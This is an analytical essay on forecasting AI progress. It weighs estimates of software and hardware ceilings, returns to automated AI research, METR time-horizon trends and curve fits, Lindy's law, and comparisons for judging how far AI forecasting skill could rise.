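AI went from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT in three years, and from there to o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in another three. The figures leave out growth in computing power, which would add to the progress. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, mainly because Davidson and Houlden then start with a higher *r* and a more distant ceiling.

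They also ran simulations with the ceiling at 7, 10.5 and 14 years of progress. When the ceiling is farther away, progress speeds up for longer and levels off higher, but the first year changes little. With the other inputs at their medians, the equations give about 3.5 years of progress in the first year if the ceiling is 7 years away, and about 4.8 if it is 14 years away. In both cases *r* falls below 1 quite early. The ceiling therefore affects where AI levels off much more than how quickly takeoff begins.

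The distance to the ceiling matters more for speed when *r*, the returns to software research, starts high, because progress then accelerates most of the way to the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden think ten years of progress in one year would require a ceiling more than ten orders of magnitude away and returns that stay favourable until AI is close to it. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a ceiling 30 orders of magnitude away or a radically new kind of AI.

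The median *r* of 1.2 is an adjusted version of an initial estimate of 1.4, which came from a study of how much more efficient image-recognition programs became as the number of researchers grew. Davidson and Houlden raised the estimate to 2.8 because efficiency gains also make AI more capable, and then to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have increasingly large computers to invent new methods for. They finally lowered it to 1.2 to allow for the easy improvements that people will have used up by 2030.

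This last step depends on the ceiling. It assumes that software was ten OOMs from its ceiling and would advance three of them by 2030, which lowers *r* by about 0.5. If the ceiling were only six OOMs away, the same step would lower *r* by 0.85, leaving it at 0.85, and progress would slow down from the start. The simulations draw *r* and the ceiling from separate ranges, which leaves out this link and probably overstates how fast progress would be when the ceiling is near.

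Other estimates of *r* don't settle whether it is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects central estimates between 0.8 and 4, including 0.83 from computer chess and 1.89 from language models, and adds its own, 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli's model has no ceiling, so it bears only on whether progress would accelerate. It also corrects what Tadepalli sees as a flaw in models like Forethought's, which treat having better researchers as the same as having more of them. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it takes over both grow fast enough. Tadepalli finds that efficiency is more likely to fall short.

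### Better chips, and more of them

A ceiling for software on fixed hardware is lower than the ceiling for AI as a whole. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds the gains available from chips to those from software.

| Source of improvement | OOMs it adds | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 13 | 13 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 19 |
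| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 24 |
| More chips, with all of the Sun's energy | 9 | 33 |

The software figure uses the same method as the later Forethought paper, but with a larger training run of 10²⁹ operations, which puts AI five orders of magnitude below human efficiency. Adding further gains of 4 to 12 orders of magnitude gives a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The figure for chip technology has a basis in physics. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, Landauer's limit, so one joule allows at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. If a simple calculation erases ten bits, the best possible chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. Present chipmaking methods would reach their limit after about a 200-fold improvement, or two OOMs. Going beyond Landauer's limit would require reversible computing, which avoids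 erasing information.

Davidson and colleagues use energy to estimate how far the number of chips could grow. AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and they suppose this could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, and collecting all of the Sun's output would multiply that by another billion. These are physical limits, which don't account for regulation, cost or demand.

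The totals are approximate. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a companion paper by the same three authors, gives about 12 OOMs for software in its main text, and 18, 23 and 32 for the running totals, because it assumes slightly less room for efficiency gains beyond the human brain. It also equates three OOMs with a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so software improvements alone would produce about four more such jumps if capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has in the past.

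Slow hardware production makes a temporary plateau more plausible. Training a new AI takes about three months, but making a new stock of chips takes many months and building a chip factory takes years. In one of the paper's scenarios, AI software improves rapidly by about three OOMs and then slows. Progress later picks up again, slowly at first and eventually very fast, as AI and robots design and build more chips. Someone who saw only the slowdown might conclude that AI had reached its ceiling, even though 20 OOMs remained.

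### How fast efficiency is improving

The measured rate of algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of how long it would take to reach a given ceiling, but estimates of that rate vary widely. Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. This estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

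*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that took different tests on a common scale, then estimates how much of each model's score comes from training compute and attributes the rest to the quality of its software. By this method, software quality improves about 6-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracks how quickly cheaper models reach a level that more expensive ones reached first. The median across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the writer's confidence in each level is about 60-fold.

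The most recent overall estimate from Epoch AI is in Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That is well above the 3-fold improvement that Ho's earlier work suggested and many forecasts still use.

| Estimate of yearly gain in training efficiency | OOMs per year | Years to cover 11 OOMs at that rate |
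|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (pretraining only) | 0.45 | 24 |
| 6 times (common scale of tests) | 0.78 | 14 |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 | 11 |
| 16 times (catching up, median) | 1.2 | 9 |
| 60 times (catching up, weighted average) | 1.8 | 6 |

The same ceiling could thus be 6 or 24 years away even if automation never sped up research. All the estimates are also less reliable because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, particularly for the later stages of training. Some companies also train models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

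Efficiency in running AI is separate from efficiency in training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, with better algorithms contributing a factor of about 3. Efficiency in running AI determines how many AI researchers a company can run on its chips. Tadepalli found that uncertainty about how fast this efficiency improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion would happen, more than all the other inputs combined.

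Faster software progress also changes Forethought's conversion from OOMs to years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If software multiplies that growth by 10, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, or by 1.7 OOMs. A ceiling 6 to 16 OOMs away then equals only about 3.5 to 9.5 years of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI's index of capability has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index doesn't separate software from compute, but it shows no sign of an approaching limit.

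No historical gain in AI efficiency is as large as the ones Forethought expects. Davidson and Houlden raise this objection themselves. The biggest well-supported example they knew of was a hundredfold fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 over three years. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) later reported a larger fall, of up to 8,000 times, in the compute needed for modest levels of capability. That is almost four orders of magnitude, still far short of Forethought's 11.

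These falls are also the wrong kind of evidence about the ceiling. They measure how few resources developers now need to match an old model, whereas the ceiling depends on how much more capable a model they could get from the same compute. Once a task is easy enough for a small model, further savings soon run out. The most capable models may have more room for improvement, though it is much harder to measure. *Secret Sauce* found that progress among these models came mostly from a nearly 5,000-fold growth in training compute, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5.

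### Can software improve without more compute?

Erdil and Barnett make the most pessimistic forecast in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), arguing that a software explosion would end within about one order of magnitude. They think research needs both ideas and experiments, and that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

The disagreement with Forethought is about one number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought's equations set it to 1. With equal weight on thinking and experiments, a hundred times as much thinking then gives ten times the research input, and more thinking can keep raising research input without limit. Erdil and Barnett point to American manufacturing, where the elasticity between workers and machines is about 0.7. With that value and the same weights,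 even unlimited thinking could raise research input only about fivefold.

Erdil and Barnett admit that nobody has a good estimate of this number for AI research, so they borrow one from factories. That is a choice of reference class, and it isn't obvious that designing an algorithm resembles running an assembly line. They add that software and experimental compute have both grown by 3 to 4 times a year in AI, faster than in other areas of software, which suggests that one depends on the other. Researchers have also automated a lot of programming and laboratory work without any explosion in scientific progress.

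Some evidence suggests that thinking can replace experiments. AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, thought a tenth of the compute would slow them by only 40%. In the TasteVal study, the best model matched the human standard with less than half the computing time by choosing its experiments better. But a twofold or tenfold change in compute is small compared with the thousands of extra researchers in Forethought's scenario, and an elasticity below 1 matters most at such extremes.

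Another problem is that much of what looks like progress in algorithms may come from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. Ho reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a tiny training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in one of 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, researchers made a couple of very good discoveries whose value rose as companies bought more chips, rather than a steady stream of discoveries.

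*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stays fixed at *T*, capability stops at *T*², however good the algorithms become, so a company that stopped buying chips would eventually stop gaining from better algorithms. The paper notes that researchers might then look for methods that suit smaller training runs, as university laboratories already do.

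The evidence for this is still thin. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for 10²³ extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. Ho also points out that AI improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this. AI researchers could keep improving data on fixed hardware. One common method, training a small model on the output of a larger one, can cut compute by a factor of 30 or more, but it requires an existing larger model, so it mostly helps others catch up.

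Ho concludes that this evidence makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, but still gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year. That is far more than Erdil and Barnett's argument would allow.

There may also be a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Extra engineers won't help, because they have to find, install and test each round of improvements before starting the next. AI research has a similar constraint, since many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

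The usual models, including Forethought's, assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell replaces this with a limit on how many can usefully work at once, which rises as tools for dividing and coordinating the work improve. An *r* above 1 is then no longer enough on its own for an explosion. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the limit makes no difference. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer or never happens, though progress could still be faster than before. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the team size at which extra agents stop helping.

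## Whether AI's own trend shows where it will level off

Some forecasters look only at AI's own record, fitting a curve to past performance to see where the curve flattens. They most often use METR's chart of time horizons, which begins with GPT-2 in 2019. The chart is good evidence of how fast AI has improved at certain tasks, but a poor guide to where the improvement will end, because the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about its ceiling.

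### Why early data can't reveal the ceiling

The standard S-curve is the logistic function. If *h* is the time horizon at time *t*, then

*h* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))).

*K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate, and *m* is the midpoint, when *h* reaches half of *K*. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and the formula reduces to

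*h* ≈ *K*e^(−*rm*) × e^(*rt*).

This is ordinary exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint now appear only in *K*e^(−*rm*), which sets the level at time zero. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same level, so forecasters can't use early data to tell the two curves apart. The ceiling shows in the data only as AI approaches it. A logistic curve is 1% below the matching exponential when it has reached 1% of its ceiling, and 10% below when it has reached 10%.

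Suppose the time horizon starts at one minute and at first grows fourfold a year. One forecaster thinks the ceiling is 10,000 minutes, or about four weeks of full-time work. Another thinks it is 1,000,000 minutes, or about eight years of work.

| Year | Minutes, if the ceiling is 10,000 | Minutes, if the ceiling is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 63.6 | 64.0 |
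| 4 | 250 | 256 |
| 6 | 2,906 | 4,079 |
| 8 | 8,676 | 61,505 |
| 10 | 9,906 | 511,856 |

Up to year 4, the two curves never differ by more than 2.5%. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the usual measurement error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. The curves don't differ by a factor of two until after year 6.5, when the lower one is already at half its ceiling. Several measurements together are more precise than one, but the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, and a slightly different rate can hide much of the gap.

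The date of the midpoint is easier to estimate than the ceiling. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold adds fewer than seven doublings, so the midpoint comes after 6.6 years on the lower curve and 10 years on the higher one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest figure, the higher ceiling delays the midpoint by only two years.

METR's real data have the same problem. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four curves to the data: an exponential, two curves that grow faster than an exponential, and one that levels off. All four matched the past about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when AI would complete tasks that take a person a month or 125 years.

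| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law (accelerating) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a certain date. The data hardly changed the date Moss had assumed beforehand, so they contained almost no information about it. A forecaster who picks one of these curves needs reasons from outside METR's data.

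### A fitted S-curve and what happened next

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, the newest from November 2025. They put the curve's midpoint at 6 June 2025, which meant that growth was already slowing. METR had previously fitted a logistic curve and found a midpoint far in the future.

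The S-curve's fit depends mostly on a few recent models, because it minimises the squared error in the time horizon itself. If the curve misses a two-hour horizon by 20%, the error is 24 minutes and its square is 576. If it makes GPT-3.5's 30-second horizon ten times too long, the error is only 4.5 minutes and its square is about 20. METR's exponential instead minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a tenfold error counts the same for an old model as for a new one. The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR fitted its curve to a different measure of error.

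Their second model treats AI as two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and computing power. The other is reasoning, which developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each has its own S-curve, and the time horizon is

*h* = *a* × base × (1 + *b* × reasoning),

where *a* and *b* are constants. The fit put the midpoint for base models at 21 November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning at 6 June 2026. If this is right, METR's chart looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base models slowed down, much as jets took over from propeller aircraft. The model's forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning. Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge how likely that is.

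The paper presents its curves as an alternative to METR's rather than a firm forecast, and it considers continued exponential growth plausible too. It acknowledges that each curve was tested on the same data used to fit it, and that its two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's. Its assumption that base ability and reasoning multiply each other, it says, still needs a lot of checking. It recommends checking which curves do better as new data arrive.

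New data soon exceeded the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. METR's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so even if it had doubled by the June midpoint, the curve would level off at around four hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. The 95% confidence interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower bound is above four hours. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the S-curve first in its list of plateaus that forecasters predicted too early, ahead of those for solar power and birth rates.

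Opus 4.6 didn't refute the two-part model, which allowed for rapid growth until the middle of 2026. But an S-curve can only double once more after its midpoint, and the curve for base models had passed its midpoint in 2024, so the two-part model allowed little more than one doubling after June 2026. METR's next update was therefore a harder test of it.

### METR's trend in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months since 2019, or just over threefold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR has added much longer tasks to its tests. There was no sign of the slowdown that the two-part model predicted, although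 five months is a short time to see one.

Simple extrapolation has done much better than the S-curve. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra raised this estimate to 24 hours because progress seemed to have sped up, and gave a 60% chance that the time horizon would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too low. A working week of about 40 hours is at the top of Cotra's range, though METR's new tasks make the comparison inexact.

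A working month is about 167 hours, just over two doublings from a 40-hour week, so at the November pace AI would reach it around July 2027. That is a few months before the earliest central date from Moss's curves, and before the exponential's 95% range begins in March 2028. This is weak evidence for the accelerating curves, because METR has changed its tasks since Moss used its data.

A forecast of slower growth can also start from a cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizable share of companies' AI computing power. The reasoning is presumably that companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but can't keep expanding it faster than the total forever. METR's November figures show no such slowdown yet, and the forecast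 period lasts another year. This forecast is more useful than a fitted midpoint because outsiders could check the cause separately if companies published how they divide their computing power.

The growth rate is also more reliable than the time horizons themselves. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, even when only a few people finished it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in these times. Counting people's failed attempts made the horizons 28–47% longer, and a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so an error that large would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon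 by only about that long.

If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would seem shorter than they would be for a typical professional. The chart would then understate both recent models' horizons and the rate of AI improvement. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

METR may also run out of long enough tasks before AI stops improving. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. That is still very few, and a statistician who works with METR commented on Moss's post that people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks. Faisal says most of the times in the November set are also estimates. If METR can't create and time enough longer tasks, its chart will become too uncertain to show whether AI has reached a plateau.

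### When a doubling doesn't mean the same thing

The regular doublings on METR's chart represent steady progress only if every doubling is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI from which models succeeded at it, then compared this difficulty with the time people needed. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

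Their method predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's, on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement in prediction came from GPT-4-era models, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. The model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more capable than the one with a 4-minute horizon, although the chart shows nearly two doublings between them.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated the models' ability without converting it into human time, and the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. The flat stretch is too short to affect the overall trend much.

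The link between a task's length and its difficulty matters more for the future, because nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks much longer than a day. If a week-long project is mostly a series of day-long ones, a model that can do a day-long project can nearly do a week-long one, and the time horizon could rise sharply with little improvement in ability. But long projects might require something that short ones don't, such as noticing days later that the original plan was wrong. In that case, the time horizon could stay flat for a year while AI kept improving as fast as before.

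A forecaster who sees the chart flatten should therefore check success rates on tasks of every length. If models are still getting better at the tasks they sometimes fail, AI hasn't reached a plateau, even if its time horizon is barely moving. If success rates have stopped rising too, a plateau is much more likely, unless models already succeed at nearly everything in the test.

### Shorter horizons in real work

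METR's chart also covers only certain kinds of work. METR reported in a January note that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which AI must operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR can't forecast how quickly models will improve at tasks that require judgment, because it has too few of them. AI's performance on these tasks could plateau without changing the chart.

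Naam thinks the chart is misleading even about AI companies' own work. The benchmark-based estimates, which run to hours, were 33 and 41 times too long by Naam's reckoning. Faisal puts the horizons in real work at only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, for an 80% chance of success. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

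If the gap between benchmark and real-work performance stayed the same size, it would delay progress on real work without lowering its ceiling. A factor of 33 to 41 is just over five doublings, so real work would follow the benchmark's curve about a year and a half later at METR's pace. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, at least at OpenAI between June and October. If that continues, AI's usefulness in real work could level off while its scores on tidy software tasks keep rising.

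Naam's figures warrant caution. They compare the companies' data with time horizons that Naam derived from Epoch AI's capability index, not with direct measurements by METR. Time horizons at 80% success also depend heavily on the statistical method. The horizon can be defined as the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of typical difficulty, or on tasks picked at random. The second figure is much shorter, because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones pull the success rate down. For one leading model, Moss's analysis gave about 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 by the second, while METR's own figure was 42. Moss's two figures differ by a factor of 22, which is nearly as large as the gap Naam describes. METR's staff questioned Moss's lower figure, and the statistician who works with METR got results about twice as high as METR's.

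Some real tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam's post addresses. If more than a fifth of the tasks that employees give a model are impossible or too vague to complete, no model can succeed at 80% of them. The 80% horizon would then stop growing, or never start, however capable AI became. Companies might end such a plateau by writing clearer instructions, even if the models didn't improve.

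Still, Naam's figures come from the kind of work that would have to speed up for AI to accelerate its own development. A forecaster who cares about that acceleration should give them more weight than a longer horizon on METR's tasks. The forecaster should also want several more months of data, because a trend from June to October is even shorter than the one behind the S-curve that failed.

### Lindy's law and the age of the trend

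If the data can't show when a trend will end, the trend's age may still provide a rough guess. Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a plateau is to understand what drives progress, such as how many data centres companies can afford. For people who don't trust anyone's understanding of AI, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has.

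Alexander illustrates this with two geysers. One last erupted 100,000 years ago, so it is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour. The other last erupted ten minutes ago and could easily erupt again while you watch.

The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose the trend has lasted *a* years so far and will last *T* years in total. The fraction that has already passed, *a*/*T*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least *x* more years if *T* is at least *a* + *x*, which means that *a*/*T* is at most *a*/(*a* + *x*). The chance of that is simply *a*/(*a* + *x*), so

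chance that the trend ends within *x* years = *x*/(*a* + *x*).

Alexander dates the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2) = 2/9, or 22%.

The chance that the trend ends within seven more years is 7/14, or 50%, so seven years is the median. The essay also says "on average", but the mean is infinite. The formula gives a 10% chance that the trend lasts at least another 63 years and a 1% chance that it lasts at least another 693, and these very long futures keep adding to the mean without limit. But if effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, in about 33 years it would pass the limit that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated for AI running on all of the Sun's energy. Anyone who accepts even the most generous physical limit therefore has reason to reject the probabilities that Lindy's law gives to these very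 long futures.

The rule also implies that the trend's yearly risk of ending is highest at the start. In Alexander's version, that risk is 12.5% in the coming year and falls with each year the trend survives. If money or electricity were the limit, the risk would instead be low now and rise sharply as companies approached the most they could spend or the most power they could get. Someone who expects that kind of limit should put the chance of a plateau in the next two years below the rule's 22% and raise it for later years.

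Alexander applies Lindy's law to the time until a trend changes shape, so the 22% covers any such change, including an acceleration, and not just a plateau. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to rise faster in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Lindy's law gives no way to divide the 22% between a plateau, a milder slowdown and another acceleration.

Whether AI's own trend shows where it will level off depends on when the trend began, and picking that date is a choice of reference class. Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative. There are also reasonable arguments for earlier and later dates.

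| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within two years | Median end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, AlexNet's success with neural networks | 14 years | 12.5% | 2040 |
| 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model | 9 years | 18% | 2035 |
| 2019, the era of ever larger language models | 7 years | 22% | 2033 |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 2028 |

The choice of start date determines which developments count as one trend. Someone who starts in 2012 treats reasoning models as a continuation of what AlexNet began, not as the start of a new trend. Someone who starts in 2024 is asking how long time horizons will keep growing tenfold a year. If that growth ended, AI might only slow to its earlier pace, which would still triple time horizons every year.

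## How far ceiling and takeoff forecasts move when the comparison changes

Forecasters who disagree about AI's ceiling often have different skills in mind and measure them on different scales, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from their choice of comparison. Scott Alexander avoids this problem in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) by using three comparisons to estimate the ceiling of one skill, predicting world events, on a single scale. His estimates are 56, 65 and 85, where 100 is roughly a perfect score.

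### Three ceilings for one skill

Alexander based the scale on results from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The average person and GPT-4 both score about 0, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores −20. The best AI forecasting system scores about 30. Professional superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, score about 35, and the best human team, Samotsvety, scores between 40 and 50. Alexander expects to see within a year or two whether AI levels off near the best humans, and thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass them.

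The lowest ceiling comes from comparing prediction markets, where people bet on events, with simple statistical models. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues, found that the markets' typical errors were only 3% smaller than the models' for American football games and 6% smaller for films' box-office takings. Reeves thinks the models may already be close to the best anyone can do, because the remaining error is due to chance. Alexander supposed that AI would improve on the best humans by as much as the markets had improved on the models. When that gain is converted into a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, and then into points on the Metaculus scale, the ceiling is 56.

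The inference from football to world events is weak because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, which makes games hard to predict. On football games, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than the score for always answering 50%. Metaculus's professional forecasters have already beaten that baseline by 0.13, about three times as much, on questions that are mostly about geopolitics.

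The markets' gain also looks bigger when compared with the gain from information the models already used. Accounting for how good the two teams were, as well as which was playing at home, reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and the markets reduced it by another 0.4. For films, the simple model already used the number of screens that would show each one and how many people had searched for it on Google.

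Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams and looked separately at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of the data. The two markets' predictions of the winning margin were typically off by 13.0 and 13.2 points, and the simple model's by 13.5, so the markets still had only a small lead. Alexander also had an AI repeat the study with recent sports bets from much larger markets. It reported almost the same result, though Alexander couldn't follow its reasoning. This is fairly good evidence that sports forecasting is near its limit, but it doesn't show how near geopolitical forecasting is to its own.

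For the middle ceiling, Alexander compared Samotsvety with ordinary professional superforecasters. In 2010, people would probably have guessed that the professionals' score of 35 was close to the maximum. Samotsvety's published record suggests a score of 50, 15 points higher. If AI beats Samotsvety by another 15 points, it will reach 65. But Samotsvety had some choice over which results to publish, and a reviewer of Alexander's draft thought 40 was more realistic. With that score, the gap shrinks to 5 points and the ceiling falls to 45, below the one from football.

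The highest ceiling comes from chess. When computers first beat the world champion in 1997, their lead was so small that a one-pawn handicap would have put the human ahead. They can now give the best humans a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three because computers may still be improving. He estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. If Samotsvety corresponds to the champion and the professionals to the grandmasters, the ceiling is about 85.

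That sum is very imprecise. If Samotsvety scores 50, three gaps of 15 points give 95, and only the unrounded 2.4 gaps give a result close to 85. If Samotsvety scores 40, three gaps of 5 points give 55. The sum also works only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, which Alexander admits is not quite true.

Some readers of the draft objected that chess is unusually easy for AI to learn, since a program can practise against itself millions of times. Alexander replied that the comparison is about how close people come to perfect play, not how hard it is to build the program. That answers the objection with respect to the ceiling, though AI could still plateau well below it. A more serious problem is that chess involves no luck, so the gap between grandmasters and perfect play can't be used to estimate how much of politics is down to chance.

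The estimates from the three comparisons are better understood as guesses at the size of the next advance than as strict ceilings. Markets improved on statistical models, and Samotsvety improved on the professionals, but neither gain rules out another.

To show what the scores mean, Alexander imagines a prediction market that gives a 50% chance to an event that will happen, and estimates the average probability that AI at each ceiling would give it.

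| Comparison | Ceiling | AI's average answer if the event will happen | Pair of answers that would produce this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets and simple models | 56 | 54% | 64% and 36% |
| Samotsvety and professional superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 67% and 33% |
| Chess programs and grandmasters | 85 | 62% | 75% and 25% |

An average of 54% can include large differences from the market on individual questions, even though it looks like almost no improvement. Suppose the AI answers 64% to half of the questions that the market puts at 50%, and 36% to the other half. If its probabilities are accurate, 64% of the events that happen will come from the first half and 36% from the second, so its average answer for those events will be 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. This AI would disagree with the market by 14 points on every question and would usually be right about the direction.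 Most people who use forecasts would find that valuable, so even the lowest ceiling fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at this task.

Changing the comparison moves the ceiling by 29 points, about the distance between GPT-4 and today's best AI forecasting system. Lowering Samotsvety's score from 50 to 40 moves the middle ceiling by 20 points and, if one uses three full gaps, the chess ceiling by 40. Even on a single well-measured skill, uncertainty about how good the best humans are affects the ceiling about as much as the choice of comparison does.

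### The four comparisons side by side

For AI as a whole, the four main comparisons don't share a scale. An empty cell in this table means the comparison implies no number.

| Comparison | Height of the ceiling | Speed of approach |
|---|---|---|
| Human range | For forecasting, 56 to 85 points, against 35 for professionals | 3 years (ImageNet) to about 49 years (chess) to cross the range |
| Animal cognition | | About 6 months per step as big as the one from chimpanzee to human, if the number of neurons explains that step |
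| Past technologies | | About 2 years (inkjet printers) to nearly 20 (incandescent bulbs) between improvements |
| Efficiency limits | 6 to 16 OOMs above the first AI that can automate AI research, on fixed hardware | 6 to 24 years to cover 11 OOMs, if automation doesn't speed up research |

The aircraft and chimpanzee comparisons have empty cells for height, yet people use them to make the boldest claims about it. Saying that AI will level off "like aircraft" or tower over people "as we tower over chimpanzees" does not specify how capable it will be. Engineers could give a jet's top speed because they knew its materials and fuel, but nobody has found the equivalent information about AI by studying jets.

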